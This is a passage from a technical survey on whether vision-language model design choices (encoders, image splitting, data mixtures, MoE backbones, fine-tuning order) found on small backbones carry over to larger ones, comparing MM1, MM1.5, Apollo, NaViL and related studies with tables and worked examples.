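At 7B, the MoE model beats the dense model on every benchmark reported. At 3B, it trails slightly on MME perception, by less than 1%, and on MM-Vet, by 1.5 points. The dense 7B model scores 1.6 points below the dense 3B model on MM-Vet, which suggests that gaps of this size on that benchmark are within the noise.

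This is a controlled comparison of dense and sparse backbones, and the sparse ones generally perform better. It doesn't test whether the other design rankings hold on a sparse backbone. That would require, for example, training the same MoE model with two different encoders or connectors, and the team used only one of each.

### What MM1.5 repeated

The follow-up, *MM1.5* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024), kept MM1's architecture and focused on training data and high-resolution images. Nearly all of its comparisons used the 3B dense model, including tests of the proportions of different kinds of instruction data, an extra training stage on 45 million text-heavy images, the resolution used in that stage, and the pretraining mixture.

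MM1.5 revises one of MM1's conclusions without changing the backbone size. Zhang's team cut interleaved documents from 45% to 10% of the pretraining mixture and raised text from 10% to 40%. This improved scores on text-heavy images by 0.85 points, on knowledge questions by 0.99 and on localisation by about 1.4, and lowered multi-image scores by only 0.05. The team compared mixtures after fine-tuning, while MM1 used few-shot scores taken straight after pretraining, which they suspect were a poor guide to final performance. The text-only data had also improved since MM1, so the change in evaluation may not fully explain the different result.

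Two comparisons did cover other model sizes, and both concern how the model splits a large image. *Static* splitting always divides the image into a 2 × 2 grid and adds a smaller copy of the whole image. *Dynamic* splitting picks a grid to suit the image's shape and resolution, so a tall receipt might become a column of four tiles. The encoder then processes each tile separately.

One of them varied the maximum number of tiles in dynamic splitting, at both 3B and 7B. Raising the limit from 4 to 16 improved DocVQA (questions about scanned documents) by 3.1 points at 3B and 6.3 at 7B. On InfoVQA (questions about infographics) the gains were 6.9 and 9.8, so the larger backbone made better use of the extra detail. Scores on knowledge questions barely changed at 3B and fell by 2.4 points at 7B. Averaged over all categories, a limit of 9 scored best at both sizes, but only by 0.1 over a limit of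 16.

The other experiment is the most useful one on scale in either paper, although it appears only in an appendix. Zhang and colleagues trained their final models with both static and dynamic splitting at every size, from 1B to 30B, and did the same for two MoE models with 64 experts each. The table gives the dynamic score minus the static score. Its first column of results averages the seven benchmarks that depend on reading text, tables or charts.

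| Backbone | Seven text-heavy benchmarks | InfoVQA | RefCOCO benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B dense | +2.0 | +9.7 | −0.6 |
| 3B dense | +4.2 | +12.7 | +0.5 |
| 7B dense | +4.4 | +12.2 | −0.6 |
| 30B dense | +4.4 | +14.1 | 0.0 |
| 1B MoE | +3.5 | +9.9 | +5.5 |
| 3B MoE | +4.0 | +9.4 | +3.4 |

For text-heavy images, dynamic splitting beat static splitting at 1B, 3B and 30B. The gain was almost the same at 3B and 30B, but smaller at 1B. Dynamic splitting needs little extra processing on average, since it produced 539,000 tiles from a sample of 100,000 training examples, compared with 500,000 for static splitting.

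The result may not generalise to other design choices. Infographics often have extreme proportions, and a fixed square grid wastes much of its resolution on them. No backbone can recover text that is too small to read in its input, so the advantage of avoiding such a grid should persist at larger scale. A choice that mainly affects how the backbone learns from the image could behave quite differently.

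In the RefCOCO localisation column, dynamic splitting makes almost no difference to the dense models but helps both MoE models by several points. Flickr30k, another localisation benchmark, shows the same pattern. With static splitting, the dense models lead the MoE models on RefCOCO by 2.7 points at 1B and 2.3 at 3B, but with dynamic splitting the MoE models lead by 3.4 and 0.6. These are single runs, but the pattern holds at both sizes and on both benchmarks.

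The dense and MoE models also change order with scale. With dynamic splitting, the 1B MoE model beats the 1B dense model on all seven text-heavy benchmarks, by 4.5 points on average. At 3B, the MoE model loses on five of the seven and trails by 1.8 points on average. On InfoVQA, the MoE model leads by 5.4 points at 1B but trails by 4.9 at 3B. Zhang and colleagues describe both MoE models as outperforming their dense counterparts, which is fair for knowledge questions but not for text-heavy images at 3B.

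This looks like a reversal, and the models with static splitting show it too, with average differences of +3.0 and −1.5. But they aren't independent confirmation, because the static and dynamic versions probably start from the same pretrained model, so one poor pretraining run for the 3B MoE could explain both deficits. The team also trained the MoE models with the dense models' settings, which may have suited one size better than the other. MM1's own 3B MoE had no such weakness on TextVQA, the one text-reading benchmark in its comparison.

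### What later large models chose

Developers of larger models have since made very different decisions about the vision encoder. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family runs from a 2B dense model to an MoE model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the team started with SigLIP 2's pretrained weights and trained the encoder further on images of varying resolution. The report's encoder ablation used a 1.7B backbone, about a thirteenth of the flagship's active parameters.

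InternVL3.5, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, also keeps a pretrained encoder, InternViT. Unlike an ordinary CLIP model, InternViT had already been trained together with a language model. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024), the report on an earlier InternVL generation, describes the steps for the 300-million-parameter version. The team first trained it to imitate a 6-billion-parameter encoder, then connected it to a language model and trained it to help predict text, and finally detached it for release.

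Brown and colleagues describe three other approaches to the encoder in models from 2026. Meta freezes the encoder in Muse Glimmer, Moonshot AI trains Kimi K3's encoder from scratch together with the backbone, and Google's newest Gemma models have no encoder.

These released models include ones with a frozen encoder, an encoder trained further, an encoder trained from scratch, and no encoder at all. The choice may matter little once a model is large and well trained, or good data may have made up for a worse choice in some of them. Their benchmark scores can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because each score comes from one design at one size.

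Qwen3-VL performs well, which makes it easy to credit components that may not have helped, such as DeepStack. An ordinary VLM passes only the encoder's final output to the backbone, while DeepStack also adds features from intermediate encoder layers at several depths in the backbone. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) tested DeepStack and left it out. Training converged faster with DeepStack, but of the ten scores compared, five were higher, four were lower and one was equal, and the averages differed by less than 0.1 points. DeepStack may still help a model as large as the 235B Qwen3-VL.

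The number of successful models can also be misleading. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines five Qwen3-VL models and two that NVIDIA built from them, and counts all seven as one design family. The 2B and 4B models also take intermediate features from different encoder layers than the larger models do, so the visual side changes along with the backbone.

Two of these families allow a partial comparison at 32B, because Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B share a language model, Qwen3-32B. *Visual Text Compression as Measure Transport* (2026) compares them on 24 text datasets, which the models read as images. InternVL leads by 0.9 points on average, while its encoder leads by 2.5 in a similar comparison at 4B. The smaller lead at 32B may not mean that the gap narrows with scale, because it averages a 4.0-point lead on one group of datasets with a 2.9-point deficit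 on the other. The encoders may also differ between the two sizes. Subtracting the 32B language model from InternVL3.5-38B leaves about 6 billion parameters, which matches the larger InternViT, and a 4B model is unlikely to use an encoder that large. The two teams also used different training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the encoder's effect even at 32B.

Apple's MM1 and MM1.5 provide a cleaner example of a successful large model whose recipe was far from the best available. For MM1.5, Zhang and colleagues reused MM1's language models at each size, so the differences below come from their other changes. Each figure is the MM1.5 score minus the MM1 score.

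| Benchmark | 1B | 3B | 7B | 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoVQA | +12.0 | +13.8 | +14.0 | +20.0 |
| MathVista | +6.1 | +12.4 | +11.7 | +16.2 |
| LLaVA-Bench | +4.1 | +0.9 | −7.3 | −8.9 |

MM1-30B was competitive when it came out, but within a year the same team's newer recipe beat it by 20 points on infographics with the same language model. On LLaVA-Bench, where another language model grades free-form answers, the newer recipe is better at 1B and 3B but clearly worse at 7B and 30B. This is one of the larger reversals in either family when whole recipes are compared. It can't be traced to any one design choice, because the pretraining mixture, the instruction data, the extra training stage and the image splitting all changed together.

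### The largest size at which each choice was compared

Developers of smaller models also choose components at one size and use them at another. The *Zamba2-VL Technical Report* compared three encoders on a 2.7B backbone, found that the one from Qwen2.5-VL performed best by a large margin, and adopted it for the whole model family, including the 7B model.

The table below lists, for each main design choice, the largest backbone on which one of these teams compared the options directly. Image splitting was tested at 30B, and no other choice was tested above 13B. For MoE models, the table gives the nominal size, which is close to the number of active parameters.

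| Design choice | Largest backbone | Study | Result at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static or dynamic image splitting | 30B dense, 3B MoE | Zhang and colleagues | Dynamic better on text-heavy images |
| One training stage or two | 13B | Karamcheti and colleagues | One stage better on localisation |
| Base or instruction-tuned backbone | 13B | Karamcheti and colleagues | No clear difference |
| CLIP, SigLIP, or SigLIP fused with DINOv2 | 13B | Karamcheti and colleagues | Fused encoder best on localisation |
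| Maximum number of image tiles | 7B | Zhang and colleagues | More tiles better for documents |
| Resolution of an undivided image | 7B | Karamcheti and colleagues | Higher resolution better |
| Frozen or unfrozen encoder | 7B | Karamcheti and colleagues | Frozen better at low resolution |
| Visual tokens in the input or cross-attention | 7B | Laurençon and colleagues | Depends on which parts can adapt |
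| Dense or MoE backbone | 7B | McKinzie and colleagues | MoE better |
| Encoder or no encoder | 6.4B | Brown and colleagues | Encoder better |
| Encoder pretrained or trained from scratch | 4B | Brown and colleagues | Scratch encoder at least as good at equal total compute |
| Pretraining data mixture | 3B | Zhang and colleagues | More text and less interleaved data better after fine-tuning |
| Type of compressing connector | 3B | McKinzie and colleagues | Little difference |

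## The view that design conclusions carry over to larger models

The best evidence that small models can guide the design of larger ones comes from *Apollo*, a study of video by Zohar, Wang and colleagues (2024). They trained the same 21 designs on four Qwen-series backbones, with 0.5B, 1.5B, 4B and 7B parameters, which produced 84 models and a score for every design at every size. Neither the Prismatic study nor MM1 has a comparable set of results.

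### The same 21 designs on four backbones

A video VLM works much like an image VLM, except that the encoder reads a series of frames and the connector compresses each clip into a fixed number of visual tokens. Zohar and colleagues paired SigLIP with one of two video encoders, LanguageBind or V-JEPA. They also varied whether the encoders stayed frozen, the clip length (5 or 10 seconds), and the number of visual tokens per clip (32 or 64). They trained models with seven combinations of these settings, each on three data mixtures labelled A, B and C.

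Zohar and colleagues used R² to measure how well scores at one model size predict scores at another. R² is 1 when the two sets of scores lie on a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Between the 4B and 7B models, it was 0.938. They call this *scaling consistency*, and conclude that design decisions made with backbones of about 2 to 4 billion parameters transfer reliably to larger ones. The 0.5B models predicted larger models' scores less well, with R² below 0.8.

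A backbone's size seems to matter more than its ability for predicting the 7B results. The 4B backbone is from an older Qwen generation than the other three, and its models score about the same on average as the 1.5B models (44.9 against 44.4), but their results predict the 7B results better.

Zohar and colleagues also tested how much training data such a comparison needs. They trained the smaller models on between 75,000 and 1 million examples and compared them with 7B models trained on the full set. For the 4B backbone, agreement with the 7B models levelled off at about 500,000 examples, while the smaller backbones gave less stable results. Based on these findings, they used a 3B backbone and 750,000 examples to choose encoders, connectors and training schedules in the rest of the study.

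Two conclusions carry over best in the appendix's raw scores. Mixture C scores highest in 27 of the 28 combinations of set-up and backbone, and trails by 0.02 points in the other. Unfreezing the encoders in the V-JEPA designs lowers the score by 1.8 to 8.4 points across every mixture and size. Testing these two choices on the 0.5B backbone alone would have led to the right decisions for 7B.

### Why a high R² can hide a change of winner

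R² describes agreement over the whole range of scores. If x is a design's score at the small size and y its score at the large size, then

R² = [Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ)]² / [Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Designs far from the average dominate these sums, and a difference of a point between two good designs hardly affects them. An invented example shows the effect.

| Design | Small model | Large model |
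|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 45 |
| Q | 50 | 55 |
| R | 60 | 66 |
| S | 61 | 65 |

The averages are 52.75 and 57.75. The numerator is 289.75², and both sums in the denominator equal 290.75, so R² = (289.75 / 290.75)² ≈ 0.993. Despite this nearly perfect agreement, S scores highest at the small size and R scores highest at the large one. Most of the high R² comes from P and Q, which nobody would have built.

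The Apollo results are similar. The six best designs at 7B all use mixture C and score between 51.36 and 53.13. Among these six, R² between the 4B and 7B scores is about 0.01, and 11 of the 15 pairs change order. The design that scores highest at 4B ranks sixth at 7B.

### Counting correct decisions

A builder choosing between two designs needs to know which one will be better at the large size. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the small-scale winner also wins at the large size. Guessing would give 50% on average. In the invented example, five of the six pairs keep their order, so decision accuracy is 83%, but the pair that changes order is the one a builder would care about most. Magnusson and colleagues define the large-scale winner by its average over three training runs, which reduces the effect of noise. Zohar and colleagues trained each design once per backbone, so some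 of the swaps in their results are probably due to chance.

The 21 Apollo designs form 210 pairs. Using each smaller backbone to predict the order at 7B gives the following results on the raw scores.

| Small backbone | R² with the 7B scores | Pairs in the same order | Rank at 7B of the small-scale winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.69 | 170 (81%) | 6th |
| 1.5B | 0.83 | 176 (84%) | 2nd |
| 4B | 0.94 | 189 (90%) | 6th |

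Zohar and colleagues describe the R² values of the 0.5B models as essentially random, but these models rank four out of five pairs correctly. Their top design is also the same as that of the 4B models. The top design for the 1.5B models is better, but only by luck, since it leads the second by 0.01 points and the second is the design that comes sixth.

An accuracy of 90% is good, but 4B to 7B is a small step. Magnusson and colleagues found 80% for text models over a step nearly four times as large. They also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to each option's results at several small sizes and extrapolating it. This could in principle catch two options whose curves cross, but it did no better than ranking the options at a single small size with the same amount of computation. That favours the simpler method, although noise in the fitted curves may have hidden some real crossings.

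Zohar and colleagues extrapolate their trend to backbones they did not train, predicting that design results at 3B to 4B would agree with results at 32B with an R² of about 0.86, and at 72B with about 0.84. The trend is based on a handful of sizes, none above 7B. Even if the estimate is right, 0.84 is close to the agreement between their 1.5B and 7B models, and 34 of 210 design pairs changed order between those two sizes.

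### What a wrong choice costs

A defender of small-scale studies can reply that most of these mistakes lower the score only slightly, because designs that change places tend to have similar scores. In the invented example, picking the second-best design loses 1 point. In Apollo, the design chosen at 4B scores 51.36 at 7B, against 53.13 for the best design and 48.8 for the average one. The small-scale test therefore gains about 2.5 points over a random choice, out of a possible 4.3.

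*Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (2026) makes a related distinction when comparing methods for choosing among 43 existing vision-language models. It judges each method mainly by the model it ranks first, and uses agreement between whole rankings as a supplementary measure. Judged by its first choice, the Apollo test did reasonably well, with a loss of 1.8 points.

The reply depends on designs that are close together at the small size staying close together at the large size. The best Apollo designs at 4B and 7B suggest that they may not. Both use V-JEPA with SigLIP, frozen encoders, 5-second clips and mixture C, and they differ only in the number of visual tokens per clip. The table gives the score with 64 tokens minus the score with 32 for this set-up on each mixture.

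| Backbone | Mixture A | Mixture B | Mixture C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | +0.53 | −0.24 | −0.77 |
| 1.5B | +1.16 | −1.24 | −1.34 |
| 4B | −0.42 | −0.37 | −0.21 |
| 7B | −0.75 | +1.64 | +1.77 |

On mixtures B and C, the extra tokens hurt slightly at all three smaller sizes but help by more than 1.6 points at 7B. This is consistent with a reversal in which larger backbones make better use of visual detail. But mixture A moves in the opposite direction, and differences under 2 points between single runs are weak evidence. A few repeated runs at 4B and 7B would show whether the change is real.

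Apollo also shows that conclusions that agree across model sizes within one study may still disagree with those of another study. On a 3B backbone, its best three-stage training schedule scored 59.2 and its best single-stage schedule scored 48.7. Karamcheti and colleagues had found single-stage training at least as good at 7B and 13B. The Apollo schedules also use different data in different stages, so both results can be correct.

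### A later test with images

*HoneyBee* (2025) tests the same idea with images and varies only the training data. The study fine-tuned 3B and 8B versions of one VLM on worked solutions to visual reasoning problems, with up to 50,000 examples per run, and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks. It reports a strong correlation between the two models' results across all its experiments and suggests that researchers can select data with a small VLM.

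The published scores mostly support this view. One experiment compared the original data with nine modified versions, such as one with image captions added to the solutions and one with text-only problems added. The top three versions rank in the same order for the 3B and 8B models. Of the 45 pairs of versions, 41 keep their order, 2 reverse, and 2 are tied at one of the sizes. The main exception is the version with only the longer half of the solutions, which ranks eighth of ten at 3B and sixth at 8B.

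Another experiment asked whether to combine data from several sources, and its results are less regular.

| Training data | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best source only | 38.8 | 41.3 |
| Best two sources | 37.8 | 39.3 |
| Best four sources | 36.7 | 39.7 |
| All six sources | 36.5 | 40.5 |

Using the best source alone gives the best results at both 3B and 8B, so a team that relied on the 3B models would have made the right choice. The other three options rank in the opposite order at 8B. Most of the differences among them are about a point, and each model is the best of five checkpoints chosen on the same benchmarks, so the reversal may be noise. It could also mean that a larger model benefits more from variety.

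HoneyBee covers about the same range of model sizes as Apollo, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Apollo experiment on larger backbones. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) reports successful predictions for models of up to 72B parameters, but they are about which backbone to use, with the visual side of the model controlled.

### A law that would keep designs in order

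Zhao and colleagues approach the question from a different direction, with released Qwen-VL and InternVL models of up to 72B. Their law for error, which they call *separable*, gives backbone size N and the number of visual tokens R a term each:

error = e∞ + A/N^α + B/R^β

They tested the models on four high-resolution image benchmarks, scaling the images to several sizes, which gave 650 combinations of model, benchmark and image size. The law had an overall R² of 0.898 when fitted separately to each model series on each benchmark.

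The form of the law matters for design rankings. Suppose two designs share all the constants and differ only in their number of visual tokens, R₁ for the first and a smaller R₂ for the second. Subtracting one error from the other removes every term that contains N:

gap = B × (1/R₂^β − 1/R₁^β)

The design with more tokens therefore has a constant advantage, whatever the size of the backbone. An older kind of law multiplies the two terms instead of adding them:

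error = D + K / (N^α × R^β)

Now the gap is

gap = (K/N^α) × (1/R₂^β − 1/R₁^β)

This gap narrows as the backbone grows. For illustration, let the gap be 4 points at 7B. The additive law keeps it at 4 points at 70B. The multiplicative law reduces it to 2.6 points if α is 0.19, or to 1.0 if α is 0.59. (These are the median values that Zhao and colleagues estimate for InternVL and Qwen-VL under the additive law.)

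The additive law fits the data better than the multiplicative one, which had 53.2% more squared error. Adding an interaction between backbone size and tokens to the additive law reduced the squared error by only about 3%, too little to justify the extra parameters.

The law was also useful for choosing among models that were not used to fit it. Zhao and colleagues left one backbone size and one image size out of the fit, then used the law to pick the best of the omitted configurations under a fixed computing budget. Over 2,379 decisions, its picks averaged 0.76 points worse than the best available. Simple rules, such as always taking the largest backbone, fell short by 4.1 to 7.6 points. The omitted size could lie in the middle of the range, so this only partly tests prediction at larger sizes.

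However, the fit cannot show that designs never cross, because both laws rule out crossing by assuming that more visual tokens help at every backbone size. Two designs can cross if their constants differ, as in the invented example in the first section, and the constants of real designs do differ. The median β is 0.17 for Qwen-VL and 4.66 for InternVL, though InternVL has few usable estimates.

That InternVL figure is very uncertain, because the way InternVL divides images into tiles often produces the same number of tokens for small and large images. Raising the image size from 224 to 2,048 pixels left the tile count unchanged for about 70% of questions. For Qwen-VL, the same change multiplied the number of tokens by 34 to 88. So most of the information about how backbone size and visual tokens combine comes from Qwen-VL.

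Zhao and colleagues changed the image size only at test time, whereas a design study would train a separate model for each resolution. A larger backbone might then learn to use the additional detail better. MM1.5 trained models with different image settings, and its results give mixed support. The advantage of dynamic over static splitting on text-heavy images stayed almost constant from 3B to 30B, as the additive law would predict. The benefit of using more tiles to read documents roughly doubled from 3B to 7B, which fits neither law.

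### Repeating small-scale choices in a larger run

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta, trained both the preferred options and some of the rejected ones at the larger size. Its models learn from scratch to handle text and to understand and generate images, so they differ from VLMs built from pretrained parts.

The small experiments used a 1.5B backbone with separate feed-forward layers for text and images, which brought the total to 2.3 billion parameters. The larger runs used mixture-of-experts models with 13.5 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them active, trained on 2 trillion tokens. Three comparisons each changed one main design choice. The table shows the preferred option's score minus the alternative's, with image understanding averaged over 16 benchmarks. The last column covers only the benchmarks on reading text and charts, which are also included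 in that average.

| Preferred option and alternative | Language | Image understanding | Text and charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% text, 25% image understanding, 5% image generation, against 50/25/25 | +1.45 | +1.66 | +2.08 |
| Images from the start, against images after 60% of training | +1.08 | +0.76 | −1.07 |
| MoE model, against a 3.5B dense model | +0.83 | +0.93 | −0.28 |

The preferred option does better in all three comparisons on both language and average image understanding. The study concludes that its principles generalise reliably to larger amounts of computation.

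The conclusion about the data mixture has the best support, because the study compared the same two mixtures at both sizes, giving the four models that a claim about scale requires. In the small runs, of 1 trillion tokens each, the 70/25/5 mixture led by 1.5 points on image understanding, close to its 1.66-point lead in the larger run. Each of the eleven measures the study reports changes in the same direction at both sizes, including image-generation loss, the only one that gets worse.

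The study compared only one pair of mixtures at the larger size, though. The small-scale search tried 21, and several others scored within half a point of the best one on image understanding, but the study did not train any of these at the larger size. It therefore tested whether a good mixture still beats a clearly weaker one, which is an easier question than whether the best mixture still beats those with similar scores.

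The other two results are less certain. All runs used the same random seed, but the small-scale search gives a rough idea of the noise. In that search, the image understanding score went from 36.1 to 35.0 to 36.8 as the share of text rose from 20% to 30% to 40%. A dip of 1.1 points between neighbouring mixtures is hard to explain except by chance, and the gains from early images and from the MoE design are both smaller than that. The model that saw images late also scored higher on text and charts.

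The increase in scale is also smaller than it looks from the total parameter counts. Total parameters rise about sixfold, from 2.3 to 13.5 billion, and training tokens double, but each token passes through about 1.5 billion parameters, roughly as many as in the small model. The study did not train a dense 13.5B model, which would use about nine times as many parameters per token.

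## The view that conclusions reverse with scale

Repeating a comparison on larger models can overturn the small-scale result. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) applied one fine-tuning recipe to Qwen2.5-VL models of 7B, 32B and 72B. One version of the recipe left the 7B model worse than before fine-tuning but gave the best results at both larger sizes.

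### A training order that fails at 7B and works at 32B and 72B

VLMs often answer questions about images they never received, and the recipe is meant to fix this. For example, when the 7B model is given a blank image and asked where the colon is most prominent, it places the colon in the upper right of the picture. Ahmed and colleagues call this a *mirage*, a term they take from earlier work.

The test has 1,000 questions. The model gets each question four times: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind (such as a different chest X-ray), and a wrong image of another kind. The *mirage rate* is the share of the 3,000 blank or wrong images for which the model answers as though the image supported the question, so lower is better. A language model, GPT-5.5, judges each answer using a caption of the image shown.

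The recipe has two stages. The contrast stage trains only the connector, so that the representation of a question matches the right image better than wrong ones. The refusal stage adapts the backbone with LoRA, using each question with all four images. Its target is the normal answer for the right image and a refusal for the other three. Ahmed and colleagues compared the following versions:

- **Stock** is the released model with no further training.
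- **E2** runs the contrast stage and then the refusal stage.
- **E3** runs the refusal stage and then the contrast stage.

| Model size | Stock | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B (E2 and E3 averaged over four seeds) | 45.0% | 9.4% | 55.0% |
| 32B (one seed) | 38.6% | 10.5% | 6.0% |
| 72B (one seed) | 28.1% | 10.1% | 2.3% |

E3's effect clearly reverses with scale. Compared with the stock model, it raises the mirage rate by 10 points at 7B but lowers it by about 33 points at 32B and about 26 at 72B. All four 7B runs ended above the stock rate, so a team that tested only at that scale would have discarded E3 as harmful.

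The order of E2 and E3 at the larger sizes is less certain. E2 leads by 46 points at 7B, far more than a change of seed could explain. E3 leads by 4.5 points at 32B and 7.8 at 72B, but these leads come from single runs. The four E2 runs at 7B ranged from 5.5% to 14.4%, a spread of almost 9 points, so variation in a single run could account for either lead. A second judge, which reads only the response, gives the same order at all three sizes, but it scores the same trained models, so it doesn't show whether new runs would give the same order.

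E2's advantage over the stock model changes more predictably, narrowing from 36 points to 28 and then 18, mostly because the larger stock models are better at recognising a blank image.

At 7B, E3 fails because training the connector last erases the model's learned refusals of wrong images, although it still refuses blank ones. It isn't clear why the larger models keep both kinds of refusal. One possibility is that Ahmed and colleagues used the same settings at every size, and that the connector training that overwrites these refusals at 7B is too little to do so at 72B. In that case, the reversal would depend on the training settings as much as on size.

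Results from other model families suggest that size is only part of the explanation. Ahmed and colleagues ran both orders on ten VLMs of 7B to 12B, some with several seeds. E3 had the lower mirage rate in only one of the eleven runs on 7B and 8B models, but in all four runs on 11B and 12B models (once by just 0.2 points). However, E3's mirage rate was 9.6% and 5.5% in two runs on InternVL3-8B but 50.4% on InternVL3.5-8B, which has the same nominal size.

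The result is also narrow, because it concerns the order of two fine-tuning stages applied to a finished VLM, which is quite different from choosing an encoder or a connector. The mirage rate doesn't count mistaken refusals of valid images, so a model that refused every question would score zero. The comparison across sizes reports those refusals only for E2, at 6.5% for 32B and 4.6% for 72B, so some of E3's lead there could come from refusing more often.

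Still, this is a controlled comparison well above 13B, and the change in E3 is too large to dismiss as noise. MM1.5 compared image-splitting options at sizes up to 30B, and their ranking on text-heavy images stayed the same. Because one design choice can transfer to a much larger model when another does not, evidence about one kind of choice is a poor guide to the rest.

### A larger encoder on very small backbones

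*SmolVLM* (Marafioti, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) reports a reversal for an architectural choice at the small end of the size range, in VLMs designed to be small enough to run on a phone. The study combined two SigLIP encoders (93 million and 428 million parameters) with three SmolLM2 backbones and averaged scores on captioning and question answering.

| Backbone | Size of the larger encoder relative to the backbone | Reported effect of using the larger encoder |
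|---|---|---|
| 135M | 3.2 times | Performance falls |
| 360M | 1.2 times | Performance rises by 11.6% |
| 1.7B | 0.25 times | Performance rises |

Marafioti and colleagues attribute the drop at 135M to a poor balance between the encoder and the backbone. The encoder is three times as large as the backbone, which is presumably too small to use the extra detail.

The description of the drop is inconsistent, though. The main text reports a significant decline at 135M, while the plot's caption describes the smallest backbone as benefiting *less* from the larger encoder. If the caption is right, the larger encoder wins at every size and its lead grows with the backbone, which would not be a reversal.

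They also did not always choose the encoder with the better score. At 360M they preferred the smaller encoder, even though it scored lower, because the larger one increased the total parameter count by 66%. At 1.7B they used the larger encoder, which they said added 10% (the listed sizes imply nearly 19%). Their recommendation therefore changes between 360M and 1.7B, while the ranking by score changes, if at all, between 135M and 360M.

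Both of those backbones are far smaller than the ones in most design studies. A 7B backbone is about fifty times the size of the 135M one. Even Apollo's 0.5B models, which predicted its 7B results least well, are larger than either. MM1 found that doubling the encoder's size usually added less than a point at 2.9B, so the effect seems to have become small and positive well before 7B. SmolVLM is good evidence that rankings can change when one part of a model becomes extremely small, but weak evidence that a 7B ranking will change at 70B.

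SmolVLM reports another design choice whose best value depends on model size. *Pixel shuffle* merges each square of r × r neighbouring image vectors into one longer vector, which divides the number of visual tokens by r². The smaller SigLIP encoder turns a 512 × 512 image into 1,024 vectors, so r = 2 leaves 256 visual tokens and r = 4 leaves 64. Larger models such as InternVL use r = 2, but Marafioti and colleagues found that their smaller models do better with r = 4 because shorter sequences are easier for them to process. This holds even though heavy compression makes it harder to read text or locate objects.

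### How a moving best value reverses a ranking

Many design choices, such as encoder size, compression or the share of images in the training data, can take a range of values. If the best value changes as the backbone grows, the better of two fixed options at small scale can become the worse one at larger scale.

Suppose that the score falls with the square of the distance from the best value. For a setting x and a backbone of size N,

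score = S(N) − k(x − x\*(N))²

where x\*(N) is the best value at that size, S(N) is the score it achieves, and k is how sharply the score drops away from it. Take two options, a and b, with a smaller than b. The score of a minus the score of b is

Δ(N) = k(b − a)(a + b − 2x\*(N))

Option a wins while the best value, x\*, is below the midpoint (a + b)/2, and option b wins once x\* has passed it.

As an invented example, suppose the setting is the percentage of images in the training data and k is 0.01. A team compares 10% with 30%, and the best percentage rises slowly with size.

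| Backbone | Best share | Loss from using 10% | Loss from using 30% | Δ(N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 15% | 0.25 points | 2.25 points | +2.0 |
| 8B | 20% | 1.00 point | 1.00 point | 0 |
| 64B | 25% | 2.25 points | 0.25 points | −2.0 |

The team would choose 10% at 1B, but at 64B 10% would be the worse option by 2 points. If the team had compared 30% with 50% instead, the same drift would only have narrowed the gap. The best value never reaches the new midpoint of 40%, so 30% stays ahead, by 10 points at 1B, 8 at 8B and 6 at 64B.

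If the best value of a design setting shifts with model size, that could also explain why Apollo's best designs changed order while most other pairs did not. Options far from the best value stay bad at every size, while the options on either side of it, which are usually the good ones, can change order as it shifts. But noise could produce the same pattern.

### The best encoder size

In *NaViL*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how the best encoder size depends on backbone size. They trained the two together on image captions, instead of starting from a pretrained encoder. They tested six encoder sizes from 75M to 2.4B parameters, and backbones of 0.5B, 1.8B and 7B.

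With each backbone, enlarging the encoder lowered the loss on held-out captions, but by less and less. Tian and colleagues define the best size as the smallest encoder for which doubling would lower the loss by less than 1% of the loss with the 75-million-parameter encoder. By this definition, the best encoder size grows with backbone size according to a power law. They conclude that a model family should not use the same encoder for all its backbones, though many do.

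The definition of the "best" encoder size includes a judgement about whether a lower loss justifies more parameters. Beyond that size, a larger encoder still lowers the loss slightly, or at least does not clearly raise it. The curve flattens out and has no peak like the one in the invented example. A large encoder may therefore have a lower loss than a small one with every backbone. The ranking changes only if the team also counts the extra parameters against the larger encoder, as Marafioti and colleagues did at 360M.

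The NaViL result is therefore stronger evidence about which encoder size to recommend than about scores. The smallest adequate encoder for a 0.5B backbone will probably be too small for a 7B backbone. The straight line is based on only three backbone sizes, none above 7B, so it is a rough guide to the encoder size a 70B model needs.

Tian and colleagues also found that the better encoder shape depended on the amount of training data. They kept the encoder at 600 million parameters and varied its shape from 3 wide layers to 48 narrow ones. Apart from the extremes, shallower encoders learned faster over roughly the first 30 million examples. That advantage faded with more data, and deeper encoders ended up slightly better at captioning. Researchers relying on a short training run could therefore have picked the wrong shape, even at the same model size.

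Brown and colleagues enlarged the encoder along with the backbone, which kept the balance between them the same. Encoder-free models still performed worse than models with encoders at every size.

The best encoder can also depend on features of the backbone other than its size. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) trained 210 VLMs by pairing 70 encoder configurations with three backbones. Encoders from the SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP families were consistently near the top, but which encoder came first depended strongly on the backbone. Backbones also differ in training data and architecture, so a change in the top encoder isn't necessarily an effect of scale.

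### The best mixture of training data

Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, carried out 268 training runs on mixtures of text, images and audio. Their models are mixture-of-experts models trained from scratch, with between 457 million and 8.3 billion total parameters. They fitted a law that predicts the loss on each type of data. Without repeated data, it has the form

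loss = E + A / [N × exp(c(1 − h))]^α + B / [D × exp(t)]^β

Here N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens of a given type (text, images or audio), and h is that type's share of the mixture. The exponent t is the combined help or interference from the other types. E, A, B, c, α and β are fitted constants that differ by type.

The constant c describes competition for the model's capacity. It is negative for all three data types, so data of other types reduces the number of parameters effectively available to each. For images, c = −0.85, so at 10% of the mixture their effective model size is exp(−0.85 × 0.9), or about 47%, of N. For text at the same share, it is 66%.

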